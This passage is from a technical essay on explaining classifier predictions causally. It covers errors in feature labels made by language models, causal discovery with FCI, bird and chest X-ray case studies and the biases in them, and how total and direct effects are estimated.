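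Checking whether the features predict the outcome doesn't help either. One classifier trained on CLIP's labels for the shapes scored 0.96 out of 1 at its task, almost as good as the 0.99 of a classifier trained on the true features. But the first classifier's features scored only 0.31 for accuracy, compared with 0.99 for the second's.

A model can also label consistently and still measure the wrong thing. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) cites Halterman and Keith's finding that a language model may label by a term's usual meaning even when the researcher has defined it differently. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) shows in simulations that an incomplete definition biases the results even as the labelling error approaches zero. For example, if the definition of "praises the food" leaves out desserts, even a perfect labeller will measure only praise for the rest of the food.

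### How labelling errors bias an effect

Suppose that a classifier predicts a high rating with probability 0.8 for reviews that praise the food and 0.4 for the rest. Half the reviews praise the food, and nothing confounds the relation. If a labeller gets a random 10% of reviews wrong, the average predictions are

labelled as praise: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76

labelled as no praise: 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.44

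and the effect appears to be 0.32 instead of 0.40. Random errors in the feature itself thus make its effect look smaller, which is fairly harmless.

Random errors in *another* feature can be much worse. In the earlier example of the coloured bars, the network responded only to orientation, and adjusting for orientation correctly gave colour an effect of zero. Now let a random 10% of the orientation labels be wrong. Among bars with the label "vertical", the share that really are vertical is

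green: (0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.99

red: (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.50

A red bar labelled "vertical" is as likely to be a mislabelled horizontal bar as a real vertical one. The network gives vertical bars a 1 and horizontal bars a 0, so colour appears to change the prediction by 0.49. The difference is the same among bars labelled "horizontal". Labelling errors, at a rate many people would accept, have made colour appear to have a large effect when it has none.

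Causal discovery has the same weakness, because it depends on finding that colour and prediction are independent once orientation is known. Liu and colleagues assume that labelling preserves every such independence. They acknowledge that a poor labeller would violate this assumption, but argue that their labels are safe because the errors are independent of the features. For GPT-3.5, their test gives a p-value of 0.03, which would normally count as evidence against independence. Even independent errors can cause the problem, as they do in the bar example, where the errors are completely random.

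Errors in the feature values can also depend on the outcome. Liu and colleagues also applied COAT to 60 brain scans, each showing a glioma, a meningioma or no tumour. One of the two features in the final graph was contrast enhancement, coded 1 if it was "typical of a meningioma" and −1 if it was typical of a glioma. A labeller would probably have to guess the diagnosis to apply these criteria, and that guess would then create part of the feature's link to the diagnosis. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into Graph of Concept Predictors* (2026) runs a similar risk because a language model gives the class label and all the feature values in a single answer.

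*RAW* (2026), which studies refusals by language models, has two checks for this. One is to repeat the analysis with a second labeller. The other is to calculate how many errors it would take to overturn the result. Suppose that predictions average 0.4 for reviews labelled as containing a complaint and 0.7 for the others. In the worst case, every complaint that the labeller missed is in a review with a prediction of 1. The formula in *RAW* then gives

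(0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5

so half of the supposedly complaint-free reviews would have to contain complaints before the difference disappeared. This is a little generous, because the missed reviews also belong in the complaint group and would raise its average. If the groups are equally large, a third is enough.

Correcting the errors is better if someone can afford to have experts label a sample. *What is a protest anyway?* uses expert labels for a tenth of the cases to correct the language model's labels for the rest. Using only the expert labels also avoids bias, but gives noisier estimates. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) instead has a language model label the same items repeatedly and estimates its error rates from the disagreements. This method needs no expert labels under some conditions, but it relies more heavily on the statistical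 model being right.

### Causal feature learning

Could an algorithm find the features by itself? Chalupka and colleagues set out to do this for any behaviour T that an image can influence, such as whether a neuron fires. They sort images in two ways. Images x and x′ are in the same observational class if

P(T | X = x) = P(T | X = x′)

and in the same causal class if

P(T | do(X = x)) = P(T | do(X = x′))

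In their main example, a hidden coin flip determines whether the image contains a vertical bar and also affects T directly. A second coin flip determines whether the image contains a horizontal bar, and that bar itself affects T. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of T is 0.1, plus 0.5 if there is a horizontal bar, plus 0.3 if the first coin came up heads.

| Bars in the image | P(T) on observing the image | P(T) if someone inserts the image |
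|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Vertical | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.75 |

There are four observational classes but only two causal ones. The feature that distinguishes the causal classes, here the presence of a horizontal bar, is what Chalupka and colleagues call the visual cause of T.

Their Causal Coarsening Theorem says that in almost all cases, each causal class consists of whole observational classes. Exceptions require a coincidence, such as the horizontal bar and the coin each adding 0.4. Images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar would then both have a probability of 0.5, and would share an observational class despite their different effects. Because of the theorem, one experiment per observational class is enough, no matter how many images there are. From the results, Chalupka and colleagues train a network to recognise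 the causal classes and then a "manipulator function", which looks for the smallest edit that moves an image into another class. In a test with bars like these, the manipulator failed almost 40% of the time at first and about 6% after twenty rounds of further experiments.

Sani and colleagues considered using this method to obtain their features, but give two reasons why it doesn't work for classifiers. The first is that nothing confounds X and Ŷ, so observing an image and inserting it lead to the same output, f(x), and the two kinds of class coincide. The method was meant to separate causes from mere correlates, but here there are no mere correlates. The visual cause of "sparrow" is then just the property of being an image that the network classifies as a sparrow. The manipulator still runs, but it only searches for the smallest edit that changes the prediction.

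The second reason is that the manipulator produces pictures. Given a photograph of an oriole, it returns a slightly different one, and a birdwatcher generally couldn't name the differences. Nobody can record a feature for the other photographs unless it has a name and a definition.

### Factors from a generative model

O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, learn features that come with a way of changing them. They train a generator g that turns a short list of numbers into an image. Some of these numbers, α, are supposed to influence the classifier, and the others, β, account for everything else in the image. Training maximises

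I(α; Ŷ) + λ × D

where I is the mutual information between α and the classifier's output, D measures how closely the generated images resemble the real ones, and λ sets the balance. If a classifier responds to colour and ignores shape, α should come to control colour and β shape.

Mutual information normally measures association, but here it measures causal influence because α and β are independent by design, so nothing confounds α and the output. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prefer it to the average causal effect, which can miss an influence that raises some predictions and lowers others. The method doesn't need labels, but it requires the classifier's gradient (how the output changes with tiny changes to each pixel), which isn't available to someone who can only submit images and read predictions.

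Requiring the factors to be independent is also a limitation when features are correlated. Wing shape and wing pattern, for example, go together in real birds because both depend on the species. Two independent factors can't reproduce this correlation, so a single factor may end up changing both. Someone also has to look at a series of generated images to decide what α stands for.

*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) learns text features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a language model's internal activity using a few active features per sentence. These features still need interpreting, and obtaining them requires access to the model's internals.

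### Chosen or learned

Sani and colleagues think that, in general, the more the data determine the features, the less likely people are to understand them or be able to act on them. If an auditor wants to know whether skin colour affects a prediction, skin colour has to be one of the features, even if an algorithm would not have chosen it. Experts can also distinguish two conditions that affect the same part of the lung. Sani and colleagues conclude that human judgement may be indispensable at this stage, and they consider this a good thing in an audit.

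The argument for learning features is that people list only the ones they think of. Sani and colleagues mention a commercial skin cancer classifier whose output depended on violet ink markings in the photographs. A dermatologist asked for the relevant features of a mole might well not think of the ink. Leaving out a feature that matters can also confound the effects of the others.

Features proposed by language models are a compromise. They come with names and definitions, and COAT uses the data to look for features that are still missing. But a language model can only propose features it can put into words, and a network may respond to textures that have no name. So it seems sensible to use learned factors and edited images to suggest features, and then have an expert define the promising ones and check a sample of the labels.

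## Learning which features cause the prediction

Once every input has a value for each feature, an analyst can add the classifier's predictions to the table as another column. For the bird photographs, each row then lists a bird's wing shape, wing pattern and other features, along with the group the network put it in. Sani and colleagues run FCI on this kind of table to learn which features affect the prediction. They need only predictions from the classifier, so the method also works on commercial systems whose owners keep the details secret.

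The algorithm takes as background knowledge that the prediction doesn't cause any of the features. This is safe because a network's output can't change a bird's wing. Its input excludes the pixels, because holding them fixed would make every feature look irrelevant to the prediction.

### How to read a partial ancestral graph

Several causal graphs usually fit the same pattern of dependence and independence. FCI outputs a partial ancestral graph (PAG), which shows what these graphs have in common. The marks at the ends of each edge indicate which causal statements hold in all of the graphs and which remain unresolved (*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, 2026).

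Each end of an edge has one of three marks. An arrowhead at a variable means that the variable does not cause the one at the other end, and a tail (a plain line end) means that it does. A circle means that it does in some of the graphs but not in others. Because of the background knowledge, every edge that touches Ŷ has an arrowhead at Ŷ, so only the mark at the feature's end can vary.

| Edge | Meaning |
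|---|---|
| Z → Ŷ | Z is a cause of the prediction |
| Z ↔ Ŷ | Z is not a cause of the prediction, but the two have a hidden common cause |
| Z o→ Ŷ | Z may be a cause, or the two may only have a hidden common cause |
| No edge | Z has no effect, except perhaps through other recorded features |

"Cause" here includes indirect causes. If a bird's size affects its wing shape and the network responds only to wing shape, size is still a cause of the prediction. An arrow from Z to Ŷ means that Z causes Ŷ, but the two may also have a hidden common cause, which matters when estimating the size of the effect.

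### The algorithm

Like the PC algorithm, FCI begins with a line between every pair of variables. It tests whether each pair is independent, first with nothing held fixed, then with one neighbouring variable held fixed, then two, and so on. As soon as a test finds a pair independent, FCI removes the line between them and records the variables held fixed in that test as the pair's separating set.

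Hidden variables can make this procedure miss some independences, so FCI does a second round of tests in which it may also hold fixed certain variables that are not neighbours of either variable in the pair. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, describe this second round as critical for getting the right answer when common causes are missing from the data. It is also one reason FCI is much slower than PC.

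FCI then looks for three variables A – B – C with no line between A and C. If the separating set of A and C doesn't include B, FCI puts arrowheads at B on both edges:

A o→ B ←o C

B is then called a collider. If B instead passed on an influence from A to C, or caused both of them, A and C would be dependent unless B was held fixed. Further rules fill in any other marks that follow from these.

### Circles, triangles and bars

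Sani and colleagues illustrate the method with computer-drawn images, adapted from those of Chalupka and colleagues. An image can contain a circle (C), a triangle (T), a horizontal bar (H) and a vertical bar (V). Triangles are more common in images with circles or horizontal bars. The label depends on the two bars.

The classifier is a neural network that detects the four shapes, followed by a formula that turns them into a score:

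score = −1.83 + 0.09C + 1.56H + 0.07T + 1.28V

It predicted the label correctly for 77.89% of the images. If each shape is coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the score is positive only when both bars are present. With only one bar, the score is at most −0.10, even if the image also has a circle and a triangle. So if the classifier predicts the label 1 whenever the score is positive, circles and triangles never change its prediction.

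Sani and colleagues leave the horizontal bar out of the table to imitate an analyst who has overlooked an important feature, so FCI gets only C, T, V and Ŷ. Horizontal bars make both a triangle and a prediction of 1 more likely. Triangles and predictions are therefore correlated, and nothing in the table explains why.

FCI finds that C is independent of both V and Ŷ, and removes those two lines. Lines remain between C and T, between T and Ŷ, and between V and Ŷ. Since C and Ŷ are independent without holding T fixed, T must be a collider:

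C o→ T ←o Ŷ

The prediction can't cause triangles, so the circle at Ŷ becomes an arrowhead, which gives T ↔ Ŷ. For the vertical bar, the background knowledge supplies an arrowhead at Ŷ but nothing determines the other end. The relevant part of the graph is

C o→ T ↔ Ŷ ←o V

The result for the triangle is correct, and we can see why without the algorithm. Circles provide a natural experiment because images with a circle have more triangles but no more bars. The classifier's average prediction is the same for images with and without a circle. If triangles affected the prediction, these averages would differ. The correlation between T and Ŷ must therefore come from something that isn't in the table.

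No variable does the same for the vertical bar. The bar does affect the prediction, but a hidden common cause could have produced the same data, so FCI can only identify the bar as a possible cause.

### The equations of an earlier version

In the 2020 version of the simulation, FCI had to hold other variables fixed to reach its conclusion. There were rectangles (R) instead of triangles, and the omitted shape was the circle. The equations were

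U₁, U₂ ~ Uniform(0, 1)

H ~ Bernoulli(U₁)

V ~ Bernoulli(1 − U₁)

C ~ Bernoulli(U₂)

R ~ Bernoulli(expit(0.75H + 0.5C))

Y ~ Bernoulli(expit(−0.5 + 2.5V + 1.75C))

A Bernoulli(p) variable is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and expit(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) turns a score into a probability. Sani and colleagues generated 5,000 images this way and trained ResNet18, a standard image network, to predict Y. The network predicted Y correctly for 81% of the test images.

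The equations make H and Y dependent here, although the paper says they are independent. A high U₁ makes horizontal bars likely and vertical bars unlikely, so a vertical bar is present in a third of the images with a horizontal bar and two thirds of those without one. As a result, Y is 1 in about 69% of images with a horizontal bar and 81% of the rest.

Fortunately this doesn't affect the conclusion. Suppose that the network responds only to V and C, as the label does. Then H and Ŷ are independent if V is held fixed, and V and R are independent if H is held fixed. FCI removes both lines, leaving a square:

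H – V – Ŷ – R – H

The separating set of H and Ŷ is {V}, which doesn't include R, so R is a collider. The separating set of V and R is {H}, which doesn't include Ŷ, so Ŷ is also a collider. The line between R and Ŷ therefore has an arrowhead at each end (R ↔ Ŷ), even without background knowledge. V is again a possible cause.

### What has to be true

The simulation satisfies FCI's assumptions by design, apart from errors in the tests. With real data, all of these assumptions are open to question.

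Under the causal Markov condition, once we know a variable's direct causes, we can learn nothing more about it from any other variable except its effects. This applies to the full causal graph, including the hidden variables. It lets FCI conclude from a correlation that two variables are causally connected, even if only through a common cause.

Faithfulness is the converse assumption that variables are independent only if the structure of the graph makes them so, and not because influences happen to cancel out. In the earlier restaurant-review example, mentioning low prices raised the predicted rating for noodle bars and lowered it equally for grand restaurants. Predicted ratings could then have the same distribution with and without the mention, and FCI would remove the line between the mention and the predicted rating. Recording the type of restaurant wouldn't help, because FCI's first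 test holds nothing fixed, and FCI never restores a line it has removed. According to *Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding* (2026), real datasets often violate faithfulness.

Sani and colleagues also assume that the causal graph has no cycles and that no feature determines another. When they interpret the edges, they further assume that nothing in the graph influenced which cases got into the dataset. FCI doesn't strictly need this last assumption, but without it the marks have a different meaning, as the X-ray experiment will show.

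Finally, the independence tests have to be correct. Averin and colleagues consider this arguably the most fragile assumption in practice. If a test wrongly finds a dependence, FCI keeps a line it should remove. If a test misses a dependence, FCI removes a line it should keep and records a wrong separating set, which can lead to wrong arrowheads elsewhere in the graph.

Other algorithms could replace FCI, but only if they allow for hidden common causes. *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery* (2025) proposes several, including a shortcut called LV-Dumb, which finds a graph without hidden variables and then outputs the corresponding PAG. The paper reports that LV-Dumb is highly accurate and needs very little computation. But one of the graphs that such a PAG represents has no hidden common causes, so the PAG can never contain a double-headed arrow and could never show that the triangle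 is not a cause.

### Possible causes and definite ones

Sani and colleagues warn that how much a PAG reveals depends on the data. It may have a circle on every edge that matters. This is a serious limitation, because features that all depend on the same label tend to produce such a PAG.

Suppose that a network responds only to wing pattern, and that wing pattern and beak shape both depend on the species. Beak shape is then correlated with the prediction, but not among birds with the same wing pattern. FCI returns

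beak o–o pattern o→ Ŷ

Wing pattern is only a possible cause because another explanation also fits the data. An unrecorded feature might affect both the wing pattern and the prediction, while the wing pattern affects the beak.

No ornithologist would take that explanation seriously. Sani and colleagues allow analysts to add background knowledge, for example that no feature causes any other. With that addition, the graph becomes

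beak ↔ pattern → Ŷ

and wing pattern is a definite cause. If the wing pattern didn't affect the prediction and only shared a hidden cause with it, beak shape and the prediction would be independent until one held the pattern fixed, which is the opposite of what the data show.

This assumption seems reasonable for birds, at least for features like beak shape and wing pattern, but it is doubtful for lungs, since fluid around a lung can make part of it collapse. In their experiments, Sani and colleagues used only the knowledge that the prediction causes nothing.

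Extra knowledge doesn't always help. Suppose the network also responds to an unrecorded feature that depends on the species, such as head shape. Beak shape is then correlated with the prediction even among birds with the same wing pattern. FCI keeps all three lines and labels both beak shape and wing pattern "possible causes", although changing the beak wouldn't affect the prediction. To rule out the beak, FCI would need a variable like the circle in the simulation, which is linked to the feature but not to the prediction. It isn't obvious where to find one when almost everything about a bird depends on its species.

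### The bird classifier

The bird photographs come from the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, which has 11,788 images of 200 species. Each image is annotated for 312 yes-or-no attributes. Sani and colleagues sorted many of the species into nine groups, such as gulls, sparrows and woodpeckers, and excluded the rest. They then removed some images from the larger groups to make the sizes more equal, which left 3,538 images. ResNet18, which had already been trained on a large collection of everyday photographs, learned to recognise the groups from 2,489 of these images. It classified 86.57% of the 529 test images correctly.

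They also merged the 312 attributes into 26 features. For example, back pattern can be solid, spotted, striped, multi-coloured or missing. Adding the prediction gave FCI 27 variables. FCI used the χ² test, which compares the number of images in each combination of categories with the number expected if the variables were independent. The threshold was 0.05, and FCI could hold at most four variables fixed at a time.

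A single run can depend heavily on chance, so Sani and colleagues ran FCI on 50 bootstrap samples, each made up of images drawn at random from the dataset with replacement. They counted how often FCI identified each feature as a cause or possible cause of the prediction. Wing shape and wing pattern were the most stable, followed by tail shape, and throat colour was a weaker candidate. Most of the other features, including wing colour and tail pattern, had no stable edge to the prediction. Sani and colleagues find these results plausible but say they have no expertise in classifying birds.

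Nobody knows the right answer, so we have to judge the result by how the method would behave if the result were wrong. There are two main reasons for doubt, each about a different part of the result.

A missing edge is weak evidence that a feature doesn't matter. Most features have five categories, so if FCI holds four such features fixed, there are 5⁴ = 625 combinations to compare within. For each combination, the test uses a table with 45 cells, one for every pairing of a fifth feature's categories with the nine predictions. That is 28,125 cells for 3,538 images, or about eight cells per image. Averin and colleagues confirm that χ² tests quickly lose power when tables become this sparse. FCI removes an edge the first time a test fails to find a dependence, and with 25 other variables there are up to 15,276 sets that it might hold fixed for a single pair. It usually tries far fewer, because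 it considers mainly neighbours, but it could still remove the edge between wing colour and the predictions when wing colour does affect them.

The edges that survive are better evidence of a connection, but the connection may have more to do with birds than with the network. If two networks classify every bird correctly, one using wings and the other using beaks, their predictions are identical, so FCI would get the same table for both and return the same graph. A table like this can therefore provide information about a particular network only through its mistakes.

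The real network made mistakes on about 13% of the test images. But the analysis seems to include all 3,538 images, and the network had trained on 70% of them, where it probably made fewer mistakes. Running FCI again with the true groups in place of the predictions would have been useful. If wing shape and wing pattern were again the top features, we would learn little from the original result about what this network responds to.

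### The pneumonia classifier

The second experiment uses chest X-rays from the ChestX-ray8 dataset, which has 108,948 images from more than 32,000 patients. Sani and colleagues took 120 images that a radiologist had marked as showing pneumonia. For comparison, they randomly chose 120 images whose reports listed no findings. They excluded one of these because some information was missing, which left 239 images. They trained ResNet18 to distinguish the two groups, and its accuracy on the test images was 74.55%. There were only about 50 test images, so the true accuracy could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

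The features were seven findings from the radiologists' reports: an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis), fluid around the lung (effusion), hazy areas in the lung (infiltration), masses, nodules, and air around the lung (pneumothorax). FCI again used the χ² test with a threshold of 0.05, this time on 100 bootstrap samples and with no limit on how many variables it could hold fixed.

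Of the seven findings, only atelectasis, infiltration and effusion were stable causes or possible causes of the prediction. Sani and colleagues call this reassuring because all three are clinically relevant to pneumonia.

The choice of images could have produced much of this result. The comparison images have no findings, so any patient in this sample with a mass, a nodule or an enlarged heart must have pneumonia.

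For example, suppose a finding occurs in 20% of patients, whether or not they have pneumonia. In the sample, 24 of the 120 pneumonia images have the finding and none of the non-pneumonia images do. Suppose also that the network ignores the finding and correctly classifies 75% of the pneumonia images and 75% of the non-pneumonia images. It will label 18 of the 24 images with the finding as pneumonia (75%), but only about 102 of the 215 images without it (47%). The χ² test gives a p-value of about 0.01. Unless another finding accounts for the correlation, FCI keeps the edge between the finding and the prediction, and reports the finding as a possible cause.

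The bootstrap samples don't protect against this bias. They all come from the same 239 images, so it appears in every sample.

A rare finding, on the other hand, could easily go undetected. If five pneumonia images show a nodule and the network labels four of them as pneumonia, the p-value is about 0.18 and the edge disappears. The edge for nodules could be missing simply because few images showed one.

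The selection also changes what the graph means. FCI can allow for selection, but a tail at a variable then means that the variable causes the one at the other end *or* inclusion in the sample. Every finding here affects inclusion, because a patient without pneumonia is included only if they have no findings. So even a definite arrow from effusion to the prediction would not show that effusion affects the prediction.

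Similarly, an arrowhead at a finding would mean that the finding doesn't affect who is in the sample, which is false for all seven findings. A correct graph could therefore never contain a double-headed arrow to a finding, and FCI could never rule out a finding the way it ruled out the triangle. Sani and colleagues report double-headed arrows between some variables in both experiments. In the X-ray graph, these probably result from errors in the independence tests.

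The network may still respond to effusions. The selection probably makes this more likely, because the network learned to tell pneumonia from lungs with nothing wrong, and any abnormality is a useful clue for that task. But the graph would look much the same whether or not the network had learned to respond to effusions.

A better comparison group would be a random sample of all patients without pneumonia, including those with other findings, and the dataset is large enough to provide one. Correcting for selection afterwards is harder. *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs with Latent Confounders and Post-treatment Selection* (2025) presents a version of FCI that handles both hidden common causes and one form of selection, but it uses interventional as well as observational data.

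### LIME and SHAP on the same images

Sani and colleagues also ran LIME and SHAP on both classifiers. In the bird images, the highlighted regions covered most of the bird. On an X-ray, LIME and SHAP could highlight an area of lung without showing which of several conditions there affected the prediction. FCI distinguished wing shape from wing colour, and infiltration from a mass, even though the features in each pair can occupy the same pixels.

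This is an advantage for someone who wants an answer in terms of wings and lungs, but it comes from the annotations, not from FCI. LIME and SHAP had only the pixels, while FCI had a table with a column called "wing shape". Any method that used the same table would also have distinguished wing shape from wing colour. For instance, one could apply SHAP to a second model that predicts the network's output from the 26 features. This would give separate scores for wing shape and wing colour, though the scores would have the weaknesses described earlier.

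The methods also differ in scope. LIME and SHAP explained the predictions for individual pictures, while FCI described thousands of predictions at once. A network might rely on wing shape in general but on another feature for a particular oriole.

The main argument for FCI is that it can distinguish causes from features that are only correlated with the prediction. The evidence for this comes from the simulated shapes. The comparison on real images doesn't test it, because nobody knows which features cause the predictions there.

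### Probabilities, numbers and generated texts

The χ² test works on categories, so Sani and colleagues used the network's predicted label rather than its probability for that label, which discards information. If hiding a wing pattern lowered the probability of "sparrow" from 0.95 to 0.60, the label might stay the same and the test would not detect the change. Using the probabilities would require testing whether a number is independent of a category, possibly while holding other variables of both kinds fixed.

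The common shortcut is to divide numbers into ranges and treat the ranges as categories. Averin and colleagues point out that this changes the hypothesis being tested. Suppose that older patients are more likely to have both an enlarged heart and a high predicted risk, and that nothing else connects the two. Heart enlargement and predicted risk are then independent among patients of exactly the same age. But if the only age groups are "under 60" and "60 or over", an 85-year-old counts as the same age as a 61-year-old, and a correlation remains. Some tests for mixed data avoid such ranges by using regression or by comparing each case with its nearest neighbours, but they need either a correct statistical model or a lot of data. Averin and colleagues list the problem as unsolved.

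Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio (2026), in *Causal Discovery for Explainable AI*, instead turn each category into a column of zeros and ones and use a test meant for numbers. The columns for one feature always add up to 1, which makes the necessary calculation impossible, so they drop one column per feature. Since the choice of column can affect the result, they run FCI once without the first category of each feature and once without the last, and then merge the graphs.

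Salgado and colleagues applied this to data on 891 passengers of the Titanic and found that sex, ticket class and age were the main causes of survival. This is weak evidence about explaining classifiers, because the outcome is whether the passengers survived, not what a classifier predicted. They describe the merging as "majority voting", but they keep an edge if it appears in either of the two graphs, so merging can only add edges. They also treat each age range as a separate variable, which violates the assumption that no feature determines another, because a passenger in one range can't be in another. They support their result by noting that SHAP ranks the same three features highest, although they argue that SHAP measures only association. They acknowledge that they haven't tested the method on data with a known answer.

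*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* explains how language models classify texts such as film reviews and descriptions of symptoms. It addresses the shortage of data by having the model rewrite existing texts to produce rare combinations of features. For example, the model might remove the sensitivity to light from "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light" but keep the headache. The method accepts a new text only if the intended feature changed and at most one or two others did. Each original text can yield up to 11 new ones per feature. An algorithm that is related to FCI but also allows cycles then learns a graph in which the prediction again causes nothing.

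The rewritten texts fill the kind of gaps that made the bird tables so sparse, and they weaken correlations that exist only because certain features usually occur together. But many of these texts are variations on the same original. Standard independence tests treat every row as separate evidence, so they tend to find dependences that aren't there.

Since nobody knows the true graph for a language model either, the paper checks whether the direct causes in its graphs predict the model's output well. For disease descriptions, these features predicted the output of three language models with an accuracy of 63% to 67%, compared with an average of 56% to 61% for other sets of features. Those averages are easy to beat, because the other sets include very small ones and exclude every set that contains all of the supposed causes. More importantly, a feature can predict the output well without causing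 it. In the example of the coloured bars, colour alone predicted the network's output 90% of the time, but repainting the bars did not change the output.

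## Estimating how large an effect is

An arrow from a feature to the prediction means that changing the feature changes at least some predictions, but it doesn't show how many. If repainting a wing changes a network's output for one bird in a thousand, the graph has the same arrow as if it changed the output for every bird. The edge stabilities that Sani and colleagues report don't measure the size of the effect either. FCI may find an edge in every bootstrap sample because the effect is large, or because the dataset is big enough to detect a tiny one.

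### Adjusting for other features

The simulated circles, triangles and bars are a good place to work out effect sizes, because Sani and colleagues give the probabilities behind the images. Their program first draws the label Y, which is 1 in 40% of images. It puts circles in a random 25% of images and draws the other shapes with these probabilities:

P(V = 1) = expit(−1.13 + 2.3Y)

P(H = 1) = expit(−2.64 + 3.112V + 1.5974Y)

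P(T = 1) = expit(−2 + 1.3C + 2.2H)

Both bars are therefore more common when the label is 1, and a vertical bar also makes a horizontal bar more likely. The classifier predicts 1 exactly when both bars are present, apart from rare errors in detecting them. On average, 10,000 images would contain these combinations:

| | Horizontal bar | No horizontal bar |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical bar | 3,613 | 905 |
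| No vertical bar | 549 | 4,933 |

The classifier predicts 1 for 3,613 of the 4,162 images with a horizontal bar (87%) and for none of the other images, so the observed difference is 0.87.

To find the effect, we need to block the back-door paths. One runs from the horizontal bar back to the vertical bar and on to the prediction, and another runs back to the label and then through the vertical bar. Adjusting for the vertical bar blocks both. Among images with a vertical bar, adding a horizontal one changes the prediction from 0 to 1. Among images without a vertical bar, it changes nothing. Since 45% of all images have a vertical bar, the effect is

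0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0 = 0.45

The observed difference is almost twice as large because horizontal bars mostly occur where there is already a vertical bar.

Weighting is another way to get the same answer. Each image gets a weight of 1 divided by the probability of its horizontal-bar value, given its vertical-bar value. Only 549 of the 5,482 images without a vertical bar have a horizontal one, so each of those 549 gets a weight of about 10. The 3,613 images with both bars get a weight of 1.25. After weighting, 45% of the images with a horizontal bar also have a vertical one, as in the whole population, and the average prediction among them is 0.45. This method is popular when there are many variables to adjust for, because it requires modeling how the feature depends on them, but not how the prediction does.

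The vertical bar needs a different adjustment. The horizontal bar lies downstream of it, so holding the horizontal bar fixed would remove part of the effect. The back-door path runs through the label instead. With a vertical bar, the classifier predicts 1 for 62% of images labelled 0 and 89% of images labelled 1. Without one, it always predicts 0. Weighting by how common the labels are gives

0.6 × 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.89 = 0.72 (from unrounded figures)

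compared with an observed difference of 0.80. Adjusting for the label is enough here only because the program has no other common cause of the two bars.

### Total and direct effects

The figure of 0.72 is a total effect. It compares images from a program that always draws a vertical bar with images from a program that never does. When the program always draws a vertical bar, 72% of images also get a horizontal bar, up from the usual 42%, and the classifier predicts 1 for all of those images.

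Suppose someone instead draws a vertical bar on every finished image. This adds no horizontal bars, so the classifier predicts 1 only for the 42% of images that already had a horizontal bar. If they erase the vertical bar from every image, it predicts 1 for none of them. The difference is now 0.42.

This second figure is an average of controlled direct effects. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, define the controlled direct effect as the effect of changing one variable while intervening to hold the variables it influences at chosen values. For the vertical bar, the controlled direct effect is 1 in images with a horizontal bar and 0 in images without one. The average of these two values, weighted by how often horizontal bars occur, is 0.42.

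| Shape | Observed difference | Total effect | Average direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Triangle | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Horizontal bar | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Vertical bar | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.42 |

The vertical bar has the largest total effect on the predicted label, but the horizontal bar has the largest direct effect. The horizontal bar's total and direct effects are equal because, apart from the prediction, it influences only the triangle, which doesn't affect the label. Adding a triangle does raise the classifier's predicted *probability* by about 0.01 on average, because the triangle's coefficient is small but not zero.

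Total and direct effects can even have opposite signs. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, give an example in which parental income P raises school funding F, and both affect graduates' starting salaries S. Leaving out the noise,

F = 2P³

S = F − P²

If income rises from 0 to 1 and funding stays the same, salaries fall by 1. If funding responds, it rises by 2 and salaries rise by 1.

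An explanation therefore has to specify which effect it reports, and the right choice depends on what people want to know. Fluid around a lung can make part of the lung collapse. An engineer who wants to know whether a network responds to the fluid itself should look at the direct effect, which corresponds to editing the fluid out of a scan and leaving the collapsed tissue as it is. A doctor who wants to know how the predictions would change if patients had the fluid drained should look at the total effect, because draining the fluid might also let the lung expand again.

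### Partial dependence plots

Jerome Friedman introduced the partial dependence plot in 2001 as a way to visualise models with many inputs. To draw one for a column of a table, an analyst puts the same value in that column for every row, leaves the other columns alone, runs the model and averages the outputs. They repeat this for other values and plot the averages. For a model g, the height of the curve at z is

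Σ_w g(z, w) × P(W = w)

where W stands for all the other columns. Zhao and Hastie point out that this is exactly the back-door adjustment formula, with g(z, w) in place of the average outcome given z and w. The curve therefore shows a causal effect if g is a good enough model of the outcome, the other columns block every back-door path, and none of them lies downstream of the column in question.

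Zhao and Hastie want to learn about the world from a model. They trained three models on house prices in 506 areas around Boston and plotted price against air pollution, assuming that pollution doesn't cause any of the other variables. Prices hardly changed until pollution was quite high, then dropped. They leave open whether the drop is causal or due to remaining confounding. In the raw data, prices are higher further from the city's employment centres. But with the other variables fixed, the model predicts higher prices for houses very close to the centres. They suggest that this is a direct effect, while the total effect also includes factors like crime, which may be higher near the centre.

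The first two conditions matter less when the goal is to explain the model itself and the features are its inputs. The plot then shows the average result of intervening on a program's inputs, and marginal SHAP is built from the same kind of average. But Loftus and colleagues prove that the plot shows only direct effects, because the other columns keep their old values. Their alternative, the total dependence plot, uses a causal model of how the inputs influence one another. When one input changes, this model updates the others before the classifier runs. The causal model doesn't have to include the real outcome.

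For a network that takes pixels, the plot must come from a second model trained on the recorded features, so all the conditions matter again. If all four shapes are recorded, a perfect second model would give the direct effects in the table above. If the horizontal bar is not recorded, the model would give the triangle an effect of about 0.14. Adjusting for circles and vertical bars removes two thirds of the observed difference of 0.41, but the true effect is 0. The plot would not reveal this error, whereas FCI's double-headed arrow between the triangle and the prediction rules out any effect.

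### When several graphs fit the data

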